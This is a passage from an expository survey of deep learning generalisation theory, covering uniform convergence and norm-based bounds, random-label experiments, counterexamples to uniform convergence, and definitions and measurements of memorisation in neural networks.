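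With no training errors, the resulting upper bound on the true error is about 98.5 per cent, on a two-label problem where guessing gives an error of 50 per cent. Considering only functions that SGD can reach would not help, because SGD found the function in this calculation. The VC dimension must also be large, because a class with a small VC dimension could not fit 50,000 random binary labels so closely.

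Uniform stability is a maximum over all possible training sets, including randomly labelled ones, so it has the same value whether a network is trained on true or random labels. A procedure that fits every training set has the worst possible uniform stability. If one image's label in a randomly labelled training set is changed from "frog" to "truck" and a second network is trained on the result, each network fits the label it was given. On the example labelled "frog", the first network therefore has no error and the second is wrong. Zhang and colleagues say this shows why an earlier stability bound for SGD, co-written by Hardt and Recht, allowed only a very few passes through the data. Weaker notions of stability take the data into account, and the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself, but theorists have found it difficult to use.

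None of this contradicts a theorem. In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) point out that the classical bounds guarantee a small gap when capacity is small, but do not establish what happens when capacity is large. Their example is a procedure that ignores its training data and always returns the same good classifier. Its gap is tiny even if the class it nominally chooses from could fit any labels. The gap depends only on the source of the data, the training set and the classifier returned. Lower bounds in learning theory do show large gaps for rich classes, but they concern worst-case sources of data, and image datasets need not come from such a source.

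### Bounds that depend on the trained network

The obvious reply to Zhang and colleagues is to use a bound that depends on the trained network. Uniform convergence allows this. In the standard method, which Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, one divides a large class into a sequence of subclasses of increasing capacity and proves a bound for every subclass at once. This makes each bound slightly looser. After training, one applies the bound for the subclass that contains the network, so a network in a lower-capacity subclass gets a better guarantee.

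Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, sort networks by how sharply their outputs can respond to a change in the input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, $\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma$, is the most it can stretch any vector. Since ReLUs never stretch anything, multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a ceiling on how much the network magnifies a change in its input. The spectral complexity is this product times a correction:

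$$R_{\mathcal{A}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L} \lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert A_i^\top - M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}$$

The $M_i$ are reference matrices fixed in advance (zero for AlexNet). The $(2,1)$ norm sums the lengths of a matrix's columns, so the correction measures how far each layer is from its reference.

The bound also needs the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Raw margins mean little. If we multiply the last layer's weights by ten, every margin grows tenfold and no prediction changes. But the spectral norm of that layer also grows tenfold, so the ratio of margin to spectral complexity stays put. With high probability, for every network and every margin $\gamma > 0$,

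$$\text{true error} \le \text{share of training images with margin} \le \gamma \;+\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert_2 R_{\mathcal{A}}}{\gamma n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where $\lVert X\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the images' squared lengths and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The number of weights appears nowhere outside the logarithms.

To test this, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD and no regularisation, once with true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, while the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The raw margins looked similar in the two runs, but after normalisation they were clearly smaller under random labels, as the first premise requires. By the same measure, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100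 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare margin distributions rather than to calculate a number, so their experiments show that the measure changes in the expected direction, but not that the bound is small.

There was already reason to doubt explanations based on the size of the weights alone. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that an overparameterised linear model can have training and test errors near zero with arbitrarily large weights. Adding a large component perpendicular to every training and test input increases the size of the weights without changing any prediction on those inputs. Zhang and colleagues saw a larger norm accompany better generalisation in practice. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method (a linear model on transformed inputs), and better preprocessing raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to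 390 while halving the test error.

### Bounds that rise as the error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, say that a satisfactory bound on the generalisation gap would be small, change with width and depth as the gap itself does, apply to the network that SGD returns, and grow as more labels become random. No bound they knew of met all four criteria. They also say that the bound should shrink at the same rate as the error when the training set grows, a requirement that others had largely overlooked.

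They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with one image per batch, and stopped when 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With $m$ training images, test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but the distance between the starting and final weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$. Both quantities are in the numerator of the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and of a similar one by Neyshabur and others, so these bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, a training set 16 times as large reduces test error to less than a third of its previous value but makes the bounds more than six times as large. A crude bound based on counting weights would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

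Nagarajan and Kolter found that choosing a larger margin did not remove the growth. Measuring distance from the centre of the region that SGD explores, instead of from the starting weights, would not help either, because networks trained from the same start on two separate samples also ended further apart as $m$ grew. Larger batches reduced the growth, so it depends on the training settings. Even so, a measure that wrongly predicts worse generalisation with more data under ordinary SGD is a poor candidate for explaining why SGD generalises.

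### A linear classifier with a memory for noise

The MNIST result might only mean that theorists had chosen the wrong norms. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore asked whether uniform convergence could work with the best possible class, keeping only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on typical training sets from the given data source. This is effective capacity restricted to the relevant data, which is roughly what Arpit and colleagues had called for. Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case where uniform convergence fails even for this class.

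Each input has a few signal coordinates $x_1$ and $D$ noise coordinates $x_2$, with $D$ much larger than the number of training examples $m$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal is $x_1 = 2yu$ for a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it reveals the label. The noise is Gaussian with variance $32/D$ in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example, which gives

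$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y^{(i)} x_2^{(i)}$$

The signal weights point in the correct direction. The noise weights are a sum of the noise in each training example multiplied by that example's label, so the classifier has stored its training set in these weights.

Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive result means a correct answer. The signal contributes $2mu \cdot 2u = 4$ on every input. On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise and contribute about 32 more. On a new input they contribute a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/D}$. If $D = 1024m$, that is 1, and the results are as follows:

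| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36, correct |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4, almost always correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

The classifier makes no training errors and gets about three in 100,000 new examples wrong. But it misclassifies every example in $S'$, the copy of the training set $S$ with all the noise reversed.

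Uniform convergence fails because of $S'$, even though nobody would draw $S'$ by accident after drawing $S$. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is as likely a training set as $S$. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, neither $S$ nor $S'$ is excluded for at least half of all draws. In at least one of these pairs, the classifier trained on $S$ has true error at most $\varepsilon$ but error 1 on $S'$. The bound must cover that difference, so it is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

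Every classifier in this class has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, but the bound is still vacuous because it is two-sided. It also covers cases where the error on a sample exceeds the true error, and these cases make the bound vacuous, although nobody worries about them in practice. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that a purely one-sided bound would not be subject to their theorem. They reply that existing techniques bound both sides, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated as one-sided, have the same limit in these examples.

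Setting the noise weights to zero produces a different classifier, for which one can get a good bound. By the theorem, uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier.

### Two spheres

The linear example has noise coordinates built in, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a neural network whose inputs have none. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units by SGD, using batches of 64 and training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training points.

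To build the bad set, they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. Points on each sphere are uniformly distributed, so the new set is as likely as the original. The network scored 0 per cent on it, even with some 60,000 points. Plots show that it fails because the decision boundary near a training point bulges outwards far enough to take in the nearest point of the other sphere as well. Near a random point, the boundary usually runs between the two spheres, as it should.

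Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD in general finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data. The simplicity would make the network generalise, while the irregularities would prevent uniform convergence. The spheres example supports this for one artificial task and one kind of network. The result also does not cover training with an explicit regulariser such as weight decay, a limitation that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats.

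An algorithm can do well on one source of data, such as photographs, even if its two-label class lacks uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why this is consistent with the classical theorem that such a class is learnable exactly when it has uniform convergence. In the theorem, learnability means success on every possible source of data.

### A defence of uniform convergence

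Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that in examples like these, no suitable class containing the learned classifier has a useful two-sided bound. They propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second classifier that resembles the learned one but depends less on the training data.

One general recipe is to forget part of the data. Let $Q$ be the random classifier that results from redrawing the forgotten part and training again. On average, $Q$ and the learned classifier have the same true error, and if the learned classifier has zero training error, then

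$$\text{expected true error} = \text{expected training error of } Q + \text{expected gap of } Q$$

Forgetting more lowers the second term but raises the first, because $Q$ no longer fits the training set exactly. An intermediate amount of forgetting may make both terms small.

Their example is a simpler version of the problem with the spheres. Inputs are strings of $2d$ bits, and the label says whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the opposites of its training examples (all bits flipped), unless those are training examples too. Its true error is at most $n/2^{2d}$, which is negligible, but it fails on the whole set of opposites, so uniform convergence fails as it did for the spheres. Now let $Q$ discard the first $k$ bits of each training example and redraw them. A string is the opposite of a redrawn example only if all $k$ redrawn bits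 match, so the error of $Q$ on the set of opposites falls to about $2^{-k}$. With 50,000 examples of 1,000 bits each, redrawing 30 bits per example is enough for the theorem of Negrea and colleagues to guarantee an expected gap of at most about 0.24 percentage points.

They treat linear regression with noisy targets similarly. The surrogate is the smallest-norm solution that fits the same inputs to noise-free targets, and they analyse the effect of the noise separately.

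This partly answers the claim that uniform convergence has nothing to offer. As Negrea and colleagues say, their method divides the explanation into a part that uniform convergence covers and a part that it does not. In the bit-string example, they could choose a good surrogate because they knew exactly where the classifier went wrong. For an image network trained by SGD, someone would first have to identify what to forget, and the paper does not attempt this.

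### Is a guarantee an explanation?

Testing the network on images it did not train on is a much easier way to get a tight guarantee. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculate how tight the guarantee remains when people also use these held-out images to choose among many models. For 10,000 images, a billion candidate models and 90 per cent confidence, their formula puts every candidate's true error at most 6.94 percentage points above its held-out error. The finite-class bound reduces this margin to 3.4 points. The candidates may depend on the training images in any way, but not on the held-out images, so if held-out results guide the search, every model it might have visited counts as a candidate.

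Kawaguchi and colleagues suggest that deep learning generalises partly because people search for good models in this way. That may explain why published networks do better than typical ones, but not why there were good candidates to find. Luck and selection among networks that had only memorised would produce nowhere near Inception's 86 per cent.

Held-out error also satisfies the first premise of Zhang and colleagues, since it differs greatly between the two runs, but it does not explain the difference. The premise is therefore only a minimum requirement for an explanation. It is reasonable to require that an explanation also predict, from something other than test images, how the gap will change when the data, the architecture or the training changes. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the 2021 version of the random-label paper, likewise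 describes the held-out check as routine and the question in its title as open.

### Comparing the measures

Several groups have tested candidate explanations by this kind of prediction. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) defines a complexity measure in such work as any quantity computed from a trained network, possibly with its training data, that should be lower when the generalisation gap is smaller. This definition no longer involves a class of models.

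In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks while systematically varying common settings, then computed over 40 generalisation measures for each network. Earlier papers had usually tested a new measure on a small set of models. On the larger set, some measures failed surprisingly, while others looked promising enough to pursue.

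But an average over thousands of networks can hide a consistent failure. For example, a measure might rank most pairs of networks correctly and still be wrong whenever the networks differ in depth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tests for such failures by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the measure moves in the same direction as the generalisation gap. It scores each measure on the family of comparisons where that measure does worst, and no existing measure scored better than chance.

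The standard is strict, and the detailed results are more favourable. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did. All were less reliable for width and depth, although some based on PAC-Bayes bounds worked across a large fraction of the settings. The finding on training set size and the seemingly contradictory MNIST result of Nagarajan and Kolter may each be right for its own settings, because the bounds in the MNIST experiment grew most with very small batches.

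These comparisons count against the margin and norm bounds in a different way from the theorem about uniform convergence. The theorem concerns what one method of proof can establish, while the comparisons test only whether the measures track the generalisation gap. The measures do worst when width and depth vary, which is also where the original puzzle about large networks arose.

### How the claim changed by 2021

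In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues claimed to "rule out all of" the three classical quantities. In the 2021 version, they wrote that their observations "rule out several standard generalization bounds". They also described the experiment differently, first as a way to define and understand effective capacity and later as a framework for "interrogating purported measures of generalization".

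The later wording fits the evidence better. The random-label runs show that effective capacity is large, but they do not give it a value that predicts anything about true labels. They have held up well as a test of proposed explanations. They rule out any measure that ignores the labels, while measures of the trained network have to be judged on other grounds. In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues still described the bounds from classical theory as vacuous for the classes that modern networks use. They then examined explanations that concern individual models and the kinds of solution the training algorithm tends to find.

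## Memorising examples and learning patterns

The random-label runs show that image networks can memorise a training set, but not that they do so when the labels are true. A network could fit 50,000 correctly labelled photographs by storing each label separately, by learning patterns that many photographs share, or by both. Researchers use "memorise" in several senses, so whether a network memorises true labels depends partly on the definition.

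### Three definitions

Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. If training on photographs looks different from training on noise, the network is not simply memorising the photographs. This definition applies to whole training runs and does not measure how much a network has memorised an individual image.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, scores each example by the effect of removing it. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and the example $(x_i, y_i)$,

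$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If the network fits every training image, the score is the chance that a network trained without the image would get it wrong. A typical frog scores close to 0, because the other frogs are enough to predict its label. A frog labelled "truck" scores close to 1.

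The average memorisation score over the training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues therefore has an average score of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. By this definition, the network memorises with true labels too, about a sixth as much as with random ones.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count stored information instead. Their "unintended memorisation" is

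$$H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta)$$

where $X$ is the training data, $\Theta$ the process that generates such data, $\hat\Theta$ the trained model, and $H$ the average number of bits needed to describe $X$ given the rest. It counts the bits that the trained model saves beyond what knowledge of the general process would save. A model that correctly answers "What is $2^{100}$?" may have stored the answer or may be able to multiply, and only stored answers should count.

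Random strings have no general pattern, so everything a model stores about them is memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style language models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. As they added strings, the stored information rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and its own family of transformers, and reports about 0.78 bits per weight.

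Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10$, or about 166,000 bits, which is only 0.1 bits for each of the small Inception's weights. Both measured capacities come from transformers, but even at the lower one, a network of that size could store the labels nearly eight times over. When Morris and colleagues trained on real text, their models began to generalise only once the data exceeded their capacity, perhaps because a full model has to share information between examples. Inception generalises although it appears to have ample spare capacity, so a shortage of storage is unlikely to explain why it does.

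### How training on photographs differs from training on noise

If a network stored each example separately, no example should be reliably easier than another. Arpit and colleagues trained a two-layer perceptron for one epoch 100 times, each time with new starting weights and a new order of the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong. With noise in place of the images, the error counts varied between examples about as much as chance would produce, which is a standard deviation of at most 5 if every example has the same probability of being misclassified. The counts varied more for real images with random labels, which suggests that the network still used some structure shared by the images.

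Arpit and colleagues next measured how much training depends on each example. Their loss sensitivity is

$$g_x^t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x} \right\rVert_1$$

averaged over training, where $L_t$ is the loss after $t$ updates and $x$ an example used earlier. Changing the pixels of $x$ changes one update and, through it, all later ones, so computing this derivative requires working back through the whole sequence. With real data only some of the examples had a high sensitivity, but with random data nearly all of them did. The difference between real and random images remained when every example had a class of its own, so that the network had to identify each one. This experiment used a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, and 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, so it is weak evidence about larger networks.

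Enlarging the training set should also require less extra training when the data contain patterns, because new examples mostly repeat what is in the old ones. Arpit and colleagues counted the epochs that a perceptron with 4,096 units per layer needed to reach 100 per cent training accuracy. Adding data lengthened training much more when they had replaced a large share of the images with noise.

In Attri and Guth's formula, $t(n) = a + b/n$, the number of passes falls as the training set grows, even with random labels, which seems to contradict this. However, the total number of image presentations is $n \cdot t(n) = an + b$, so each additional image adds about 10 presentations with true labels and 35 with random ones. The two studies used different networks, data and stopping rules, and their results for the number of passes still conflict. In both, extra data requires more training when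 there is no pattern to learn.

The last experiment tracks how complicated the learned function becomes. An image $x$ is a critical sample if the network, with class scores $f_i$, predicts a different class for some nearby input $\hat{x}$:

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) \ne \arg\max_j f_j(\hat{x}), \qquad \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_\infty \le r$$

The second condition means that no pixel changes by more than $r$. Arpit and colleagues used $r = 0.3$ on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too small to see. The critical sample ratio is the number of critical samples divided by the number of images tested. A high ratio means that decision boundaries pass close to many images. Arpit and colleagues searched for $\hat{x}$ by moving the image along the sign of the gradient and adding random noise at each step. This search can miss an $\hat{x}$ that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

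For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the ratio on validation images rose during training and then levelled off. It ended higher for random labels and noise images than for real data. When Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, and the ratio rose sharply as the network went on to fit the wrong labels.

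"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. The evidence for this order is good when some labels are wrong, because the network has to memorise the wrongly labelled examples. When all the labels are true, there is no such clear way to tell memorisation from pattern learning, and the claim rests mostly on the gradual rise of the critical sample ratio.

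### Gradients that reinforce each other

Arpit and colleagues do not define a simple pattern independently of how early in training networks learn it. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski propose a mechanism that does not rely on the idea of a simple pattern. Each training step follows the average of the examples' gradients. Gradients that point the same way for many examples add up, while a component that helps only one example is divided by the number of examples and nearly vanishes. The weights therefore change most in directions that help many examples, and removing any one example barely changes those directions.

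Their illustration uses a linear model with six weights, trained on four examples and tested on one. Each label is $+1$ or $-1$. Each example has its own feature, which equals its label and is zero for all the other examples. The sixth feature equals the label for every example in the "real" data and is always zero in the "random" data.

Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights. On the real data, all four training examples push up the shared weight, so it grows four times as fast as each private weight. The model fits the labels when the shared weight and each private weight add up to 1, which happens at 0.8 and 0.2. On the test example, whose private feature never occurred in training, the output is 0.8 times the correct label. On the random data, each private weight has to reach 1, and the output on the test example is 0. Private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0 would also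 fit the real data perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't reach that solution.

To measure this in a network, Chatterjee and Zielinski define the coherence of the per-example gradients $g$ as

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g \rVert^2\right]}$$

For a sample of $m$ examples, $m\alpha$ is roughly how many examples, including itself, each example helps during a step. It equals $m$ if all the gradients are identical and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other. In the toy problem, it is 2.5 for the real data and 1 for the random data.

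Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet with no explicit regulariser, and again with noise in place of the images. In a sample of 50,000 real images, $m\alpha$ peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 while the loss was falling. With noise images it usually stayed below 5. AlexNet was an exception. Its $m\alpha$ reached 40 even on noise, though its peak on real images was more than twice as high. Measured layer by layer, the first layer's value stayed near 1 on noise but not on real images. They suggest that the first layer did the memorising and the later layers treated the examples alike. This explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It also means that coherence measured over a whole network cannot reliably identify memorisation.

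When half the ImageNet labels were random, the correctly labelled images had more coherent gradients than the rest, and the network learned them much faster. Chatterjee and Zielinski also obtained stronger evidence by intervening in training. On MNIST, they clipped the most extreme values for each weight among the 100 per-example gradients in a batch, to suppress gradient directions that only a few examples share. Clipping the eight largest and eight smallest values severely limited the network's ability to fit corrupted labels, and it slowed learning much more on fully random labels than on true ones.

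The ImageNet experiments used a version that needed less computation, replacing the average of three small batches' gradients with their median for each weight. The network then learned nothing from pure noise images, although ordinary training fitted them. When half the images were noise, it learned mainly the real half. On the ordinary images, the median reduced the generalisation gap only from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points. Suppressing weak directions stops a network from memorising noise but leaves most of the gap on real photographs, so by Feldman's definition the network is still memorising many of their labels.

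Coherence also offers another explanation of why some examples are easy. Chatterjee and Zielinski collected one set of ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 reliably learns early and another that it learns late. The early set had higher coherence. When they trained on one image at a time, images from the two sets took about equally long to fit, so an image seems to be easy because of what it shares with others. A network trained only on hard images correctly classified 17 per cent of new easy images, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on easy ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that easy images are simply those far from a boundary that the hard images define.

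### Inside the two kinds of network

Shared patterns should also leave traces in the finished weights. David Yunis's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looks for them in the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the amounts by which it stretches inputs along different directions. Dividing each singular value $\sigma_i$ by their sum gives a share $p_i$, and the thesis defines effective rank as the entropy of these shares:

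$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This is low when a few directions dominate and high when many matter about equally.

Yunis trained a perceptron on true and on random labels until it made no training errors. The middle layers ended with a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. With true labels, the strongest output directions of one middle layer also stayed aligned with the strongest input directions of the next, while with random labels this alignment appeared and then disappeared. A VGG convolutional network and an LSTM gave similar but weaker results, though the LSTM never fitted all its random labels. Yunis suggests that the low rank reflects structure shared by images of the same class. The comparison shows a correlation but does not establish that low rank causes good generalisation.

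A network trained on random labels can still learn about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves that first-layer weights align with the principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary. The proof uses symmetry and assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the starting weights favour no direction, and the labels are random. Reversing the data along one principal component then leaves the distribution of inputs, labels and starting weights unchanged, so it cannot change the distribution of trained weights either. But the reversal would flip the sign of any correlation between the weights along that component and those along another, so the correlation must be zero. The weights therefore vary along the same axes as the data.

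Maennel and colleagues found close alignment on CIFAR-10 as well, although photographs are not Gaussian. The alignment also occurred with true labels, probably because a patch of a few pixels contains almost no information about the class.

Training on random labels can make later training faster. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. In between, they rescaled the weights to their original size, because larger weights alone can change the speed of training. The network learned the new images faster than one that started from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, it learned more slowly than the one that started from scratch. They trace the slowdown to the later layers, which had specialised in the old labels and had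 more units stuck at zero. Final test accuracy on true labels was lower in both cases. Anagnostidis and colleagues found that random labels erase class information from a network's final representation. This is compatible with Maennel and colleagues' results, since early layers can learn general features of images while later ones lose the information that distinguishes the classes.

### Why memorising rare examples can help

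Feldman argues that memorisation can be necessary for the best possible accuracy, even when few labels are wrong. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, for example different species in different surroundings. A few of these are common and a great many are rare. Suppose the learner cannot predict the label of a subpopulation until it has seen a member. In a training set of $n$ images, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorising the label of such an image improves accuracy on its whole subpopulation if that subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data, but gains nothing if the image is an outlier that will never recur. With only one image, the learner can't tell which case applies, so it does best to memorise the label in both.

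Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing:

$$\text{expected error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of single examples not fitted}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation (not the coherence above). The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the $i$th most common having frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 per cent of the training examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these left unfitted adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15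 per cent, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

The argument also applies to a mislabelled image if the label it was given is still the most probable one based on all the other information available to the learner. It does not apply to a mislabelled image from a common group, because the other images in the group indicate the correct label. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, adds that many memorised rare examples have no significant effect on any test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised examples can also help in combination. The argument's weak point is its model of the data, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend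 to typical datasets.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Removing each image separately would take millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, every one on a random 70 per cent of the training set. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. These images are therefore more useful than average, but a network trained without them still keeps most of its accuracy.

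The theory also predicts that memorising a single training image should improve accuracy on particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs include 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image.

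Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2 per cent of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the paired test images alone, accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some of the benefit from these training images is an artefact, because the pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had a smaller influence, and most of these showed similar objects in different photographs.

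These results bear on a disagreement with Arpit and colleagues, who found that dropout can hinder the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Feldman and Zhang reject the inference that memorisation is unnecessary, because the networks with dropout still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, which requires memorising the atypical ones. I think both sides are right, but they use "memorisation" in different senses. Networks do treat photographs differently from noise, and they also memorise many individual labels, some of which raise test accuracy by a few points.

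### Classifiers that barely memorise labels

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, study classifiers that have much less opportunity to memorise labels. A large network first learns features from the images without labels, for example by being trained to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. A simple classifier, such as a linear one, then learns to predict the labels from these features while the network's weights stay fixed. On ImageNet, one such method reached 79.8 per cent accuracy, against 80.5 per cent for a network of the same architecture trained with labels from the start.

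To analyse the gap, Bansal and colleagues imagine replacing a small share $\eta$ of the training labels, such as 5 per cent, with random ones. They always score predictions against the original labels. Let $\text{Train}$ and $\text{Test}$ be the accuracies without added noise, $\text{Train}(\eta)$ the training accuracy with it, and $\text{NTrain}(\eta)$ the accuracy on just those training images that received a wrong label. Then

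$$\text{Train} - \text{Test} = \underbrace{[\text{Train} - \text{Train}(\eta)]}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{[\text{Train}(\eta) - \text{NTrain}(\eta)]}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{[\text{NTrain}(\eta) - \text{Test}]}_{\text{rationality}}$$

because the middle terms cancel. Replacing any negative bracket with zero gives an upper bound on the gap. The robustness term is usually small. The rationality term compares a dog that the training set labels "cat" with a dog that is not in the training set at all. As Bansal and colleagues put it in a less technical account, *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, getting the wrong label should be no better than getting none, so this term should be around zero or negative.

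That leaves memorisation. A network that fits every label it is given is wrong on every mislabelled image, so $\text{NTrain}(\eta)$ is zero and the bound on the gap comes to 100 per cent, which is vacuous. For the two-stage classifiers, Bansal and colleagues prove that the memorisation term is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the simple classifier alone. The size of the feature network does not matter, even if it learned from the same images. The resulting bounds on the gap are informative for many such classifiers on CIFAR-10 and for some on ImageNet.

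With 50,000 images and 5 per cent noise, the bound is below 100 per cent only if $C$ is under 250, and describing a linear classifier with thousands of weights takes far more bits than that. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a smaller quantity for $C$ in their experiments, based on how much information the classifier's errors carry about the label noise. They estimate it by training with noisy labels, so the bound is partly a measurement of how little the classifier memorises.

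An ordinary network also consists of features followed by a linear last layer, but the theorem does not apply to it because the theorem requires features learned without labels. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer thousands of times on random 70 per cent subsets. Only 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen features already contained information about the labels of the images left out when the last layer was retrained.

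## Weight decay and dropout

Networks trained on true labels memorise many individual images, and the random-label runs show that they could memorise far more. In 2017 researchers usually explained why these networks also generalise by pointing to regularisation, mainly weight decay and dropout. Zhang and colleagues turned these methods off, found that image networks still did well on new images, and concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

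### What makes a regulariser explicit

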